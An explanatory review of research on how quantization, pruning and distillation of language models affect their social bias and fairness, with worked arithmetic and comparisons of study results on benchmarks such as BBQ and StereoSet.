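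Large language models fit the assumptions less well than small classifiers do. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, then continue with different data and a different objective. The main training loss also measures how well the model predicts the next token across a huge collection of text, which is different from the loss on a hiring decision. Even if the training loss reached a minimum, the gradients of the hiring loss for two groups of applicants need not cancel.

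Careful pruning can also avoid most of the harm. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, used the same celebrity photographs as the blond-hair study and removed 90–95% of the weights without a significant increase in any of their measures of bias. They trained for longer, chose which weights to remove across the whole network instead of layer by layer, and trained one network on 40 attributes together. Beyond 95%, bias increased for some attributes and the share of uncertain predictions rose. They could identify the photographs most at risk using only the uncompressed model's output, which supports the idea that borderline cases are vulnerable. But the study also suggests that the harm depends heavily on how developers compress a model.

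### Mechanisms specific to text

Models learn rare language forms from few examples. In African American English, "he be coughing" means that he coughs regularly, which could matter in triage. A model that has seen few such sentences may score the correct reading only slightly above a wrong one, and compression could reverse that order. These errors would affect dialect speakers most, because they use these forms most often.

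Evidence from current language models complicates this explanation. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, using factual questions about well-known and obscure subjects. The original models were far more accurate on well-known subjects, but after compression they generally kept a larger share of their correct answers about obscure ones. The difference was small with 4-bit quantization. With a method that prunes a fixed number of weights from every small block, the share kept was 23 to 40 percentage points higher for obscure subjects than overall.

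Compression therefore does not always remove rare knowledge first. But the original models answered few of the obscure questions correctly, and those few may have been easy to guess. Recalling a fact also differs from understanding a dialect, so the result weakens the rare-forms explanation without refuting it.

Distillation can disadvantage a minority through averaging. Training adjusts the student to reduce its average mismatch with the teacher. If 95% of the training texts come from group A and 5% from group B, the average mismatch is:

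0.95 × mismatch on A + 0.05 × mismatch on B

A change that lowers the mismatch on A by 0.01 lowers the average even if it raises the mismatch on B by 0.18. A student with enough capacity can match the teacher on both groups, but a very small one may have to match it less closely on one group to match it better on the other. The student may also copy the teacher's own errors on B. Findings on how distillation affects bias are mixed. Kolluri and colleagues cite an earlier study of speech models in which distillation increased gender bias and decreased age bias.

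Quantization can favour some writers through the choice of sample text. Many methods run a small sample, called calibration data, through the model and choose the rounded weights that best reproduce each layer's original output on it:

reconstruction loss = average of ‖W′x − Wx‖²

Some compression methods round a layer's weights and use a sample of text to decide which rounding errors to correct. Suppose rounding turns a weight of 0.5 into 0.6. If the input this weight multiplies is 0.01 throughout the sample, the output is off by only 0.001, so correcting the weight would barely reduce the error on the sample. If another kind of text raises that input to 2, the output is off by 0.2.

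*When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that rounded weights with the lower loss on the sample can have the higher loss on other text. The weights keep their advantage if and only if no permitted shift in the inputs adds more to their loss, relative to the alternative's, than they gained on the sample. In an experiment with a 1B Llama model quantized to 3 bits, 560 sets of changes all reduced the loss on a sample of Wikipedia text, but 413 of them made the model worse at predicting other Wikipedia text. In another example, weights that fitted the sample 1.8% worse reproduced the original output on general web text 15% better.

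A better calibration sample would not remove all the variation in error between texts. *SPEAR* (2026) measured the error from 4-bit quantization on nine input texts, using three models and three quantization methods. The error varied widely between texts for every combination of model and method, including those with round-to-nearest, which uses no calibration data. Neither paper compared texts written by different demographic groups. A model calibrated on encyclopedia articles could plausibly handle a CV in standard English better than a complaint written in dialect, but these experiments do not show this.

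### Reasons compression might help

Compression can also act as regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on data with some deliberately wrong labels. With suitable levels of pruning, the networks largely stopped fitting the wrong labels while still fitting most of the correct ones. Accuracy on new images improved in 11 of 13 tests and did not change in the other two.

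This could help a minority group if a hiring model has memorised past mistakes, such as the arbitrary rejection of a few qualified applicants. But the wrong labels in the experiment were random. If recruiters consistently underrated one group, their decisions form a pattern that a pruned model can still learn. Pruning also most affected the training examples with the most influence on the model, which include unusual but correct cases as well as mislabelled ones. Some of the benefit came from the extra training that accompanies this kind of pruning, and an organisation that only quantizes a finished model does not get that benefit.

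Larger models can also be less fair than smaller ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in the celebrity photographs. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the group it did worst on. Networks large enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60% of their worst group, although their average accuracy was better.

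This happens because of spurious cues, which are features that predict the answer in the training data without being the reason for it. Few of the men in the photographs are blond, so a network can do well by using gender as a cue and memorising the exceptions. It then fails on blond men it has not seen. A small network cannot memorise as many exceptions, so it has to learn what blond hair looks like. A large CV-screening model might similarly rely on a hobby that was common among past recruits and memorise the good applicants who lacked it.

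Small models had this advantage only under certain conditions. The researchers had given the minority groups extra weight in training, and without that weighting, networks of every size did badly on the worst-served group. In simulations, larger models did better on that group when the groups were equal in size or when there was no misleading cue.

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested ordinary training, without the extra weight, on a wider range of models. Larger models did no worse on the worst-served group, and larger pretrained models often did better. This was also true of BERT, an early language model, on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. *AGRO* (2022) likewise found that larger pretrained models had higher average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, but that the gap between the two did not change.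 If that held for a hiring model, a smaller replacement would make more errors overall and on the worst-served group, without widening the gap between them.

These comparisons are between models of different sizes that were trained separately. A pruned or quantized copy starts out relying on the spurious cues that the large model learned, so it may not have the advantage that Sagawa and colleagues found in small networks.

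## Does quantization change a model's bias?

Quantization changes many individual answers, especially at 4 bits or fewer, but researchers disagree about whether it makes models more biased on average. Two large studies tested similar models. Hua and colleagues found that increases and decreases in bias roughly cancelled out, while Marcuzzi and colleagues found that answers tended to become more stereotyped. The results differ partly because the studies obtained and scored answers differently.

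### Rounding to 8 or 4 bits

A quantized model stores each weight as a small whole number and multiplies it by a step size shared across a block of weights. Suppose a block contains the weights 0.70, 0.12, −0.33 and 0.04. A common 4-bit scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The largest weight maps to 7, so the step is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.1, and each weight is rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.1. With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127 and the step is about 0.0055.

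The model multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the results. The last row of the table gives this sum for the inputs 1, 2, 1 and 3.

| | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.7 |
| Second weight | 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.1 |
| Third weight | −0.33 | −0.331 | −0.3 |
| Fourth weight | 0.04 | 0.039 | 0.0 |
| Output | 0.73 | 0.728 | 0.60 |

The 8-bit output is off by 0.002 and the 4-bit output by 0.13. A single large weight can make the rounding much coarser. If the block also had a weight of 2.8, the 4-bit step would grow to 0.4 and the second weight would round to zero. Blocks are therefore small, typically 64 or 128 weights, as Slyman, Kanneganti and colleagues (2024) explain in *You Never Know*.

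The bit count on a quantized model's label is approximate because many quantized files keep sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) measured two "4-bit" files at 4.9 and 5.2 bits per weight.

### GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant

GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error. In the example, rounding the fourth weight to zero lowers the output by 0.12. Raising the second weight from 0.12 to 0.18 restores it, because that weight's input is 2. The second weight then rounds to 0.2, which makes the output 0.04 too high, so the third weight moves from −0.33 to −0.37 and rounds to −0.4. The final output is 0.70, compared with 0.73 originally and 0.60 after simple rounding. The real method spreads each correction over many weights and uses a whole sample of calibration text.

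These corrections suit the inputs in the sample. For a text with the inputs 1, 3, 1 and 0, the original output is again 0.73. Simple rounding gives 0.70, but the GPTQ weights give 0.90. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) adds a penalty for bias to the calculation, which is otherwise based only on the size of the error.

AWQ finds the weights that multiply large inputs, because rounding errors in those weights change the output most. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down by the same factor. If it multiplies the fourth weight by 4, the weight becomes 0.16 and rounds to 0.2, while its input falls from 3 to 0.75. Their product is 0.15, which is closer to the correct 0.12 than the zero that simple rounding gave.

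SmoothQuant makes activations easier to round when a few are far larger than the rest. If one activation is 100 and the others are around 1, the step between 8-bit values is about 0.8, so an activation of 0.3 rounds to zero. SmoothQuant might divide the large activation by 10 and multiply its weight by 10. Their product stays the same and the step shrinks to about 0.08, but the larger weight is now harder to round accurately.

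### Early findings

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) concluded that 4-bit models kept the trustworthiness of the originals and that moderate quantization could improve fairness. At 3 bits, trustworthiness fell significantly. They tested models from the Llama 2 generation, and their evidence on unfair decisions came from a single task, predicting from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000.

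Kirsten and colleagues (2024), whose tests Marcuzzi and colleagues later reused, found that quantization's effect on bias depended on the model. AWQ at 4 bits did not make Llama 2 or Llama 3.1 agree with stereotypes more often, but it significantly increased stereotyping by Mistral 7B. In one example, a model had to choose between people whose descriptions differed only in gender. The original Mistral chose "regardless of their gender", while the 4-bit version picked the non-binary person.

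Slyman and colleagues quantized eight models that match images with text, and also found no consistent direction in how bias changed. Each study used so few models and tests that it was hard to tell whether the effect really varied or the measurements were noisy.

### Changes in both directions

Hua and colleagues tested 10 models from the Llama, Ministral and Qwen families, with 0.5B to 14B parameters, and quantized each in five ways. One version of each model used simple rounding to 8 bits. The other four had 4-bit weights and used simple rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, or SmoothQuant followed by simple rounding. The original and quantized models produced 5.1 million responses to questions from 13 bias datasets.

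Nine of the datasets offer fixed options. For these, the researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to each option and took the most probable one as its answer. This gave every model an answer to every question, so the researchers could compare each quantized model's answers with the original model's, question by question.

They used permutation tests to decide whether a change in a bias score was larger than chance would produce. For each question, they randomly either swapped the two models' answers or left them in place, then recalculated the difference between the models' scores. Repeating this 1,000 times showed how large a difference to expect if quantization had no systematic effect. Of the changes in scores, 17.8% were significant, or 11.4% after correcting for the number of tests. Increases and decreases in bias were about equally common.

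Significant changes were much more common at lower precision. They occurred in about 2% of measures with 8-bit weights. With 4-bit weights, they occurred in 9% of measures for GPTQ, 11% for AWQ, 12% for simple rounding and 13% for SmoothQuant with simple rounding. SmoothQuant may have done poorly because it made the weights harder to round in order to make the activations easier to round, but the activations stayed at 16 bits.

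Larger models were not more stable. Across Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B, stability showed no steady trend with size. Models of similar size also differed widely, with scores changing significantly in 2% of measures for Qwen 2 7B, 7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 9% for Ministral 8B.

Quantization flipped 13–14% of responses on BBQ and on a word-association test without significantly changing the overall scores. BBQ, a widely used test of stereotypes, describes two people and asks a question about them, such as which of two visitors to an engineering event is the engineer. In its ambiguous version, the text gives no evidence either way, so the correct answer is "unknown".

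The highest flip rate, 21%, came from FMT10K, a dataset of conversations, and is less reliable. An automatic judge, Llama Guard 3, classified each reply as biased or not, and nobody checked its accuracy on that dataset. A graduate student did check its decisions on other datasets. When it reported no change, it was right 88% of the time, but only 64% of the changes it reported were real, and on some datasets only 40–55% were. The true flip rate on FMT10K could therefore be well below 21%.

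### Uncertain answers flip most often

A model's uncertainty before quantization is a good guide to which of its answers will change. Hua and colleagues measured it with normalised entropy:

uncertainty = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) ÷ log K

Here K is the number of options and p₁ to p_K are their probabilities. The result is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if all are equally likely. The study counted values above 0.66 as high and values up to 0.33 as low. With two options, an 83–17 split gives about 0.66 and a 94–6 split about 0.33, so "high uncertainty" includes answers that many users would consider fairly confident.

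| Dataset | Share of answers with high uncertainty | Changed, high uncertainty | Changed, medium | Changed, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction | 92% | 6% | 0% | no answers |
| Credit default | 62% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| StereoSet | 84% | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| BiasLens (role-play questions) | 29% | 18% | 6% | 0% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 22% | 21% | 12% | 6% |

After quantization, highly uncertain answers usually changed 10–20% of the time, and confident ones less than 2%. Income prediction and BBQ were the exceptions. On BBQ, even confident answers changed 6% of the time.

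The income and credit tasks are the closest to real high-stakes decisions. Their fairness scores barely changed, but individual predictions did. Highly uncertain predictions made up 92% of all income predictions, and 6% of them changed, so about 5.5% of all income predictions changed. The same calculation gives about 7% for credit, or 700 of every 10,000 loan applicants.

The researchers also retrained Qwen 2.5 0.5B to be more or less certain of its answers to BBQ questions, then rounded its weights to 4 bits. The more uncertain they made it, the more answers flipped. This suggests that uncertainty causes flips, although the retraining may have changed the model in other ways. The result also fits the idea that compression mainly affects cases near the decision boundary.

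### The groups affected

The largest shifts did not follow a simple pattern of harm to minorities. On BBQ, Hua and colleagues calculated the share of answers about each group that became biased minus the share that became unbiased. By this measure, biased answers about short people fell by a net 14.1 percentage points in a 14B Qwen model with GPTQ, while biased answers about men rose by a net 18.6 points in a 0.5B Qwen model with simple rounding to 4 bits.

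The paper presents these two figures as a contrast within a single model, but they come from different models. The figure for short people is also based on only 64 questions, so it reflects a net change of nine answers. The 0.5B model's answers became much more stereotyped about both women and men, with biased answers about women rising by 17.0 points, nearly as much as those about men.

Averaged over all 50 quantized models, the shifts were only −1.1 points for short people and +1.6 for men. But an organisation runs one model, and the average is a poor guide to how that model's answers will change.

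### More stereotyped answers

Marcuzzi and colleagues tested four models, each in seven quantized versions. Two were the chat models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The other two were Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model, R1. The researchers used GPTQ and AWQ to quantize weights, and SmoothQuant to quantize weights and activations.

On ambiguous BBQ questions, they subtracted the number of answers that went against a stereotype from the number that followed it, then divided by the total number of answers:

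bias score = 100 × (stereotyped − opposite) ÷ (stereotyped + opposite + unknown)

A score of 7 means that stereotyped answers outnumber opposite ones by 7 for every 100 questions.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B | R1 Llama 8B | R1 Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| AWQ, 8-bit weights | 5.7 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 7.0 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| AWQ, 3-bit weights | 13.0 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
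| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 6.3 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| SmoothQuant, 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

Llama's bias score nearly doubled with AWQ at 4 bits and more than tripled at 3 bits. A general test would not have revealed the problem at 4 bits, because Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 63.1% to 64.8%. At 3 bits, accuracy fell to 42.6%, a loss most buyers would notice. SmoothQuant lowered Llama's bias score but also cut its MMLU accuracy to 47.5%.

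Most of the evidence that quantization increases bias comes from Llama. AWQ did not raise Qwen's bias score at any precision, and the two reasoning models' scores changed by at most a few points.

The results on decisions are weaker still. In one test, the models predicted income from 200 descriptions of people. The demographic parity difference between men and women rose in 19 of the 28 combinations of model and quantized version, fell in seven and stayed the same in two. For Llama with GPTQ, it rose from 6.1 points to 13.8 at 8 bits but fell to 0.2 at 4 bits, so decisions did not become steadily less fair as the rounding became coarser. With only 200 descriptions, a few changed predictions can move the difference by several points.

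A larger test used 9,450 prompts about hypothetical decisions, such as whether to approve a request, and measured the probability of a yes. The gaps between groups changed by less than 2 points. In another test, the models had to pick a person by gender or race or say "prefer not to answer". Stronger quantization made them choose the neutral answer less often. That test had only 140 prompts, and few real systems would ask a model to make such a choice.

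### Why the two studies disagree

The score that Hua and colleagues used for ambiguous BBQ questions is algebraically the same as the one Marcuzzi and colleagues used, so the formula cannot explain their different results, but the way each study obtained answers could. Hua and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options, and "unknown" had a probability close to zero. The models were in effect choosing between the two people, so quantization could do little except switch one for the other. Marcuzzi and colleagues had the models reason in writing before answering. A quantized model could then move from "unknown" to a stereotype, which would hardly ever happen in the study by Hua and colleagues.

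When a model writes out its reasoning, small rounding errors also have more chances to affect the result. Hua and colleagues found that most quantized models departed from the original's wording less than a quarter of the way through a response. After that point, the quantized model is building on different text from the original model.

In the study by Marcuzzi and colleagues, tests based on probabilities and tests based on written answers gave opposite results. On one dataset of paired sentences, Llama favoured the more stereotypical sentence 73.4% of the time before quantization and 66.7% with 3-bit AWQ (50% would mean no preference). The researchers concluded that the model had become less certain rather than less biased, because quantization made both kinds of sentence less probable.

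In open-ended writing, whether compression appears to increase bias can depend largely on which judge scores the answers. Ferrara tested versions of a recent 27B Qwen model compressed to as little as 1.1 bits per weight. Accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions stayed near 97%, but Claude Sonnet 5, an independent judge, found stereotypes in about a quarter of the open-ended answers. That share rose from 23.8% at 4 bits to 26.6% at about 1 bit, with no further rise between 2 bits and 1 bit. When a small Qwen model judged the answers, the share was lower but rose more, from 4.2% to 7.8%.

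Refusals and unusable answers could also affect the comparison. Hua and colleagues had none on fixed-option questions, whereas Marcuzzi and colleagues removed them before scoring. Suppose a model gives 100 stereotyped answers, 60 opposite ones and 840 "unknown" ones. Its score is 40 ÷ 1,000 as a percentage, or 4. If quantization makes 200 of the "unknown" answers unusable, the score rises to 40 ÷ 800, or 5, although the model gives no more stereotyped answers than before. Quantization did increase the share of unusable answers, but this effect alone would explain Llama's rise from 3.8 to 7.0 only if 46% of its answers had become unusable, so it is unlikely to be the main cause.

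Precision also explains part of the difference. Hua and colleagues did not test 3-bit weights, which produced some of the largest increases in the other study. They found 8-bit weights fairly safe, but Llama's BBQ score rose significantly in all three 8-bit versions that Marcuzzi and colleagues tested, so using 8 bits lowers the risk of a change but does not remove it.

The studies also describe the effect on groups differently. Marcuzzi and colleagues concluded that quantization generally affected groups alike, except in some tests of fairness and in BBQ scores for religion and gender. They compared a few large groups, such as men and women. Hua and colleagues highlighted the largest changes among many small groups, some with only 32 questions, where large swings are more likely by chance. Their averages across models show small shifts for most groups, which is closer to what Marcuzzi and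 colleagues concluded.

### The role of "unknown" answers

Some of the apparent increase in bias may be an increase in guessing. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters at several levels of precision, using 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions, each asked five times. The table shows averages across the models. The "opposite" row is 100% minus the other two rows.

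| Answer | 16 bits | 3 bits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown (correct) | 76.4% | 63.1% | −13.3 points |
| Stereotyped | 17.5% | 24.2% | +6.7 points |
| Opposite | 6.1% | 12.7% | +6.6 points |

Rath and Maliakkal conclude that quantization weakens what models learned about withholding judgement, so the models fall back on stereotypes from earlier training. The figures fit the weakening well but not the return to stereotypes, because answers that went against the stereotype rose as much as stereotyped ones. The net bias score would have risen only from 11.4 to 11.5. People would still receive more unjustified answers, but the extra ones would not favour either side.

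They also looked at questions to which the original model had never given a stereotyped answer in five attempts. After quantization to 8 bits, 0.1–0.9% of these questions received at least one stereotyped answer, depending on the model. This rose to 2.2–5.6% at 4 bits and 6.0–21.1% at 3 bits. These figures don't capture answers that became less stereotyped. On questions where the original models had almost always given the stereotyped answer, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 96% to 71% at 3 bits.

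Quantization can also make a model answer "unknown" too often. Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, tested 10 models with between 135 million and 12 billion parameters, each in five quantized versions. They included BBQ questions whose text contains the answer, so "unknown" is wrong. Biased answers became less common in 26 of the 50 quantized models, but 20 of those 26 also gave more unwarranted "unknown" answers.

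The largest change occurred in SmolLM2 1.7B when both its weights and activations were quantized to 8 bits. Biased answers fell by 15.1 percentage points and unwarranted "unknown" answers rose by 16.0, while accuracy fell only from 43.3% to 42.9%. A test that counted only biased answers would have shown a large improvement. After the same change, a system that assesses insurance claims could ask people for more evidence when they had already supplied enough.

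The effect of quantization on bias also depended on how the question was worded. Paxton and colleagues gave the models the same task in five phrasings, and only 14 of the 50 quantized models showed a change in biased answers in the same direction for all five. Two researchers who tested the same quantized model with different prompts could easily reach opposite conclusions about its bias.

Paxton and colleagues then took questions that the models had answered with "unknown" and removed that option. This forced the models to choose one of the two people, which revealed the direction of any bias. These biases hardly changed at 4 bits. Across models and social categories, the rates before and after quantization had a correlation of at least 0.975 and typically differed by about one percentage point.

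## Do pruning and distillation change a model's bias?

Pruning and distillation can each increase or decrease a model's bias, depending on the model, the method and the test. Some reported decreases occur because the model has lost ability, and a model that is guessing picks stereotyped and opposite answers about equally often. This is clearest in heavily pruned models. There is less evidence on distillation, and most of it comes from small models distilled from language models released in 2018 and 2019.

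### How pruning selects weights

A pruning method ranks the parts of a model by importance and removes the lowest-ranked ones. Magnitude pruning treats the weights closest to zero as least important. Wanda, a common method for large language models, also considers the inputs that each weight multiplies, which it measures on a sample of text:

importance = |weight| × typical size of its input

Suppose four weights are 0.70, 0.12, −0.33 and 0.04, and their inputs are 1, 4, 1 and 3. The output is 0.97. Magnitude pruning of half the weights deletes the two closest to zero, 0.12 and 0.04, and the output falls to 0.37. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input, which gives scores of 0.70, 0.48, 0.33 and 0.12. It therefore deletes −0.33 and 0.04, and the output is 1.18, which is closer to the original. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted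 ones, and *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) is a version that takes bias into account.

All of these methods can be unstructured, but ordinary software still stores the resulting zeros and calculates with them. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, found that Mistral 7B took up 14.5 gigabytes and needed about 0.27 seconds per question on an Apple computer, regardless of how many weights they removed. Semi-structured pruning zeroes a fixed number of weights in every small block, such as two in every four. Some Nvidia chips can process this pattern faster.

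Structured pruning makes a model smaller and faster, but can also damage it quickly. When Wu and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on factual questions fell from 26.0% to 2.3%. Most research on bias in pruned language models concerns unstructured pruning, the kind least likely to save an organisation money.

### What a student model learns to match

In distillation, the student's training loss measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's:

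loss = −(p₁ log q₁ + … + p_K log q_K)

Here p₁ to p_K are the teacher's probabilities for the K options and q₁ to q_K are the student's. Developers often soften the teacher's probabilities first, so the less likely options have more influence. At a common setting, a 90–10 split becomes 75–25. Developers may also add a second term for the correct answers, or train the student to reproduce the teacher's intermediate values.

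The student is often a cut-down copy of the teacher. In *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?*, Xu and Hu (2022) distilled GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator with 12 blocks, into students with 4 to 10 blocks. Most of the students started with the teacher's weights. A student can also have a different design from its teacher, as with open decision models trained to imitate Jev.

Unlike quantization, distillation involves training on new text. A student can therefore differ from its teacher because it is smaller, was trained on different text or was trained for less time. Few studies separate these causes.

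### Lower bias scores in early distilled models

Xu and Hu had GPT-2 and smaller models distilled from it (students) continue thousands of prompts, and used an automatic classifier to count toxic continuations. Smaller students produced less toxic text on all four sets of prompts. They also chose the stereotypical pronoun less often on WinoBias, which compares sentences such as "The farmer asked the designer what she could do to help" with the same sentence using "he". There was no clear change on StereoSet, another test of stereotypes.

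One explanation is that a large model memorises toxic text and a smaller one forgets it. Size alone did not seem to explain the lower scores, because a family of chat models trained separately at three sizes showed no such trend. But the students trained on only about 1% of the text used for GPT-2, and they predicted text less well. On the toxic prompts, most of them also wrote continuations about half as long as GPT-2's, so there was less text that could be toxic. Xu and Hu acknowledge that weaker language ability could explain the lower scores.

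Gonçalves and Strubell (2023) reported in *Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias* that distillation and 8-bit quantization both reduced bias. They tested BERT, the related model RoBERTa, and their distilled versions, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa. StereoSet gives a stereotype score, for which 50 is neutral, and a language score, which is the share of cases in which the model rates a meaningful sentence above a meaningless one. A capable model has a language score near 100, and a model that guesses scores about 50.

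| | Language score | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.2 | 60.3 | 57.0 | 59.7 |
| DistilBERT | 53.9 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 49.9 |
| RoBERTa | 89.0 | 66.3 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 89.2 | 64.3 | 61.3 | 65.4 |

DistilBERT looks almost perfectly neutral, but its language score is close to chance. DistilRoBERTa kept its language ability and nearly all of its bias.

A simple calculation shows how much of a lower bias score guessing could explain. If a model guesses on a share g of the questions and otherwise answers as before, both of its scores move towards 50 in the same proportion:

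new score = 50 + (1 − g) × (old score − 50)

DistilBERT's language score implies that g is about 89%. The formula then predicts stereotype scores of 51.2 for gender, 50.8 for race and 51.1 for religion, close to the reported ones. Guessing alone could therefore account for nearly all of the apparent improvement. Guessing explains less of the result for 8-bit BERT, whose language score fell only to 81.2. The formula predicts that its gender score would fall by 0.9 points, but it fell by 3.3.

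DistilBERT's near-chance language score may itself be a mistake. Ramesh, Chavan and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study on the Impact of Model Compression Techniques on Fairness*, tested the same models. On CrowS-Pairs, another stereotype test, their scores for BERT and DistilRoBERTa are almost identical to those of Gonçalves and Strubell, but DistilBERT's are very different: 61.0 instead of 47.0 on race, for example. On StereoSet, Ramesh and colleagues used a measure that combines the two scores:

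combined score = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) ÷ 50

This score can never exceed the language score. They gave DistilBERT 69.5, which would be impossible if its language score were 53.9. One team may have used a different copy of the model or loaded it incorrectly. DistilBERT performed nearly as well as BERT in other experiments, so the near-chance score of 53.9 is less plausible. One of the best-known examples of distillation reducing bias may therefore be a measurement error.

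The combined score also has a weakness, because it doesn't separate bias from poor language ability. A score of 54 could come from a neutral model that can barely process language, or from a capable model (with a language score of 90) that chooses the stereotype 70% of the time. Ramesh and colleagues describe a student model called MiniLMv2, which scored 53.9, as more biased than BERT, but that score alone could reflect poor language ability instead.

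### Errors in text classification

Tests on practical tasks are closer to high-stakes use. Ramesh and colleagues trained original and compressed models to detect toxic comments, then checked how often the models scored a harmless comment that mentions a group as more toxic than a toxic comment that mentions no group. This mistake leads a platform to remove innocent posts about minorities.

| | How often the harmless comment scored higher |
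|---|---|
| BERT | 6.6% |
| BERT, 8-bit | 6.7% |
| BERT, 90% pruned | 6.8% |
| DistilBERT | 10.8% |
| RoBERTa | 5.3% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 7.9% |

The opposite mistake, in which a toxic comment about a group scored lower than a harmless comment that mentions no group, rose only slightly, from 2.5% with BERT to 2.8% with DistilBERT. DistilBERT seems to have relied more on the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity, since a general loss of ability would probably have increased both mistakes. A version of MiniLM, another distilled model, did slightly better than BERT, so distillation does not always cause this problem. The pruned BERT may have done well because its developers pruned it during its original training, which let the remaining weights adapt.

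The same study compared sentiment labels for pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in standard American English and one in African American English. BERT labeled the two sentences differently in 327 pairs and DistilBERT in 402. The net increase came entirely from pairs where the African American English sentence received the more positive label, so DistilBERT was less consistent but not more negative toward the dialect. A BERT model with 85% of its weights removed labeled the sentences differently in 487 pairs, while one with 90% removed did so in only 333. This irregularity suggests that differences between training runs matter as much as the amount of pruning.

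In *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?*, Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024) compared BERT with 18 compressed versions on three tasks and looked for the group on which each model did worst. They trained every version five times. The table shows average accuracy, then accuracy on the worst group.

| | Sentence logic (MultiNLI) | Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Court opinions (SCOTUS) |
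|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.6 / 64.1 | 93.0 / 52.2 | 82.6 / 50.4 |
| DistilBERT | 80.1 / 58.4 | 92.9 / 50.4 | 81.0 / 46.4 |
| BERT-Tiny (distilled) | 64.9 / 19.3 | 92.0 / 54.3 | 63.0 / 0 |
| 80% structured pruning of attention heads | 78.8 / 52.6 | 92.8 / 52.9 | 79.9 / 33.3 |
| 8-bit, static quantization | 78.0 / 57.6 | 92.4 / 35.2 | 75.3 / 16.4 |

On sentence logic and court opinions, compression usually hurt the worst-performing group more than the average, as the theory of unequal loss predicts. But on toxic comments, results for the worst-performing group improved in 10 of the 11 distilled or structurally pruned models. Gee and colleagues suggest that BERT fits this dataset too closely and that smaller models generalise better.

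Only the toxic-comment task involves groups of people. The groups in the sentence-logic task depend on whether a sentence contains a word such as "never", and those in the court task depend on whether a ruling was liberal or conservative. Some of the court groups have only three or four test cases, so a score of zero there means little.

The group the model handled worst consisted of toxic comments, so a higher score for that group means the model caught more of them. But overall accuracy fell slightly, which implies more mistakes on other comments, most likely harmless ones flagged as toxic. Moderators might be more willing to accept this trade-off than the people whose posts are removed.

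Rounding to 8 bits gave the study's clearest example of a loss that average accuracy doesn't show. Average accuracy on toxic comments fell by about half a point, but accuracy on the worst group fell by 17 points. When the researchers included the rounding in training, the worst group scored 60.2, higher than with the original model.

### Pruned chat models

In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested larger models: Llama 2 and Tülu 2, a chat model based on it, both at 7B and 13B. They made 32 pruned versions and three quantized versions of each. Quantization mostly preserved both ability and bias. Pruned models began to differ noticeably from the originals once about 40% of the weights had been removed.

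Some heavily pruned models scored close to zero for toxicity because they produced nonsense, which the classifier did not rate as toxic. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy dropped while bias stayed the same or rose. Models fine-tuned after pruning recovered some ability, but they showed more bias on these questions than models fine-tuned before pruning.

Overall scores also didn't show changes for particular groups. With 8-bit weights, Llama 2 13B's bias score rose by 9.4 points for age and fell by 1.2 for combinations of race and gender. Xu and colleagues found no clear pattern in which groups gained or lost as pruning increased. Wu and colleagues found the same problem in newer models. After they removed 15% of Llama 3.1 8B's layers, its preference for stereotypes on WinoBias rose by about 7 points in examples about men and fell by about 9 in examples about women, but the overall change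 was small.

In a comparison at about equal memory, a quantized model scored higher than a smaller model and a pruned one. Tülu 2 13B with 8-bit weights needs about as much memory as the uncompressed 7B version. It scored 56.7% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, against 55.8% for the 7B model and 51.3% for a 13B model with half of its weights pruned. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the quantized model scored 55.6%, the 7B model 32.3% and the pruned model 44.4%.

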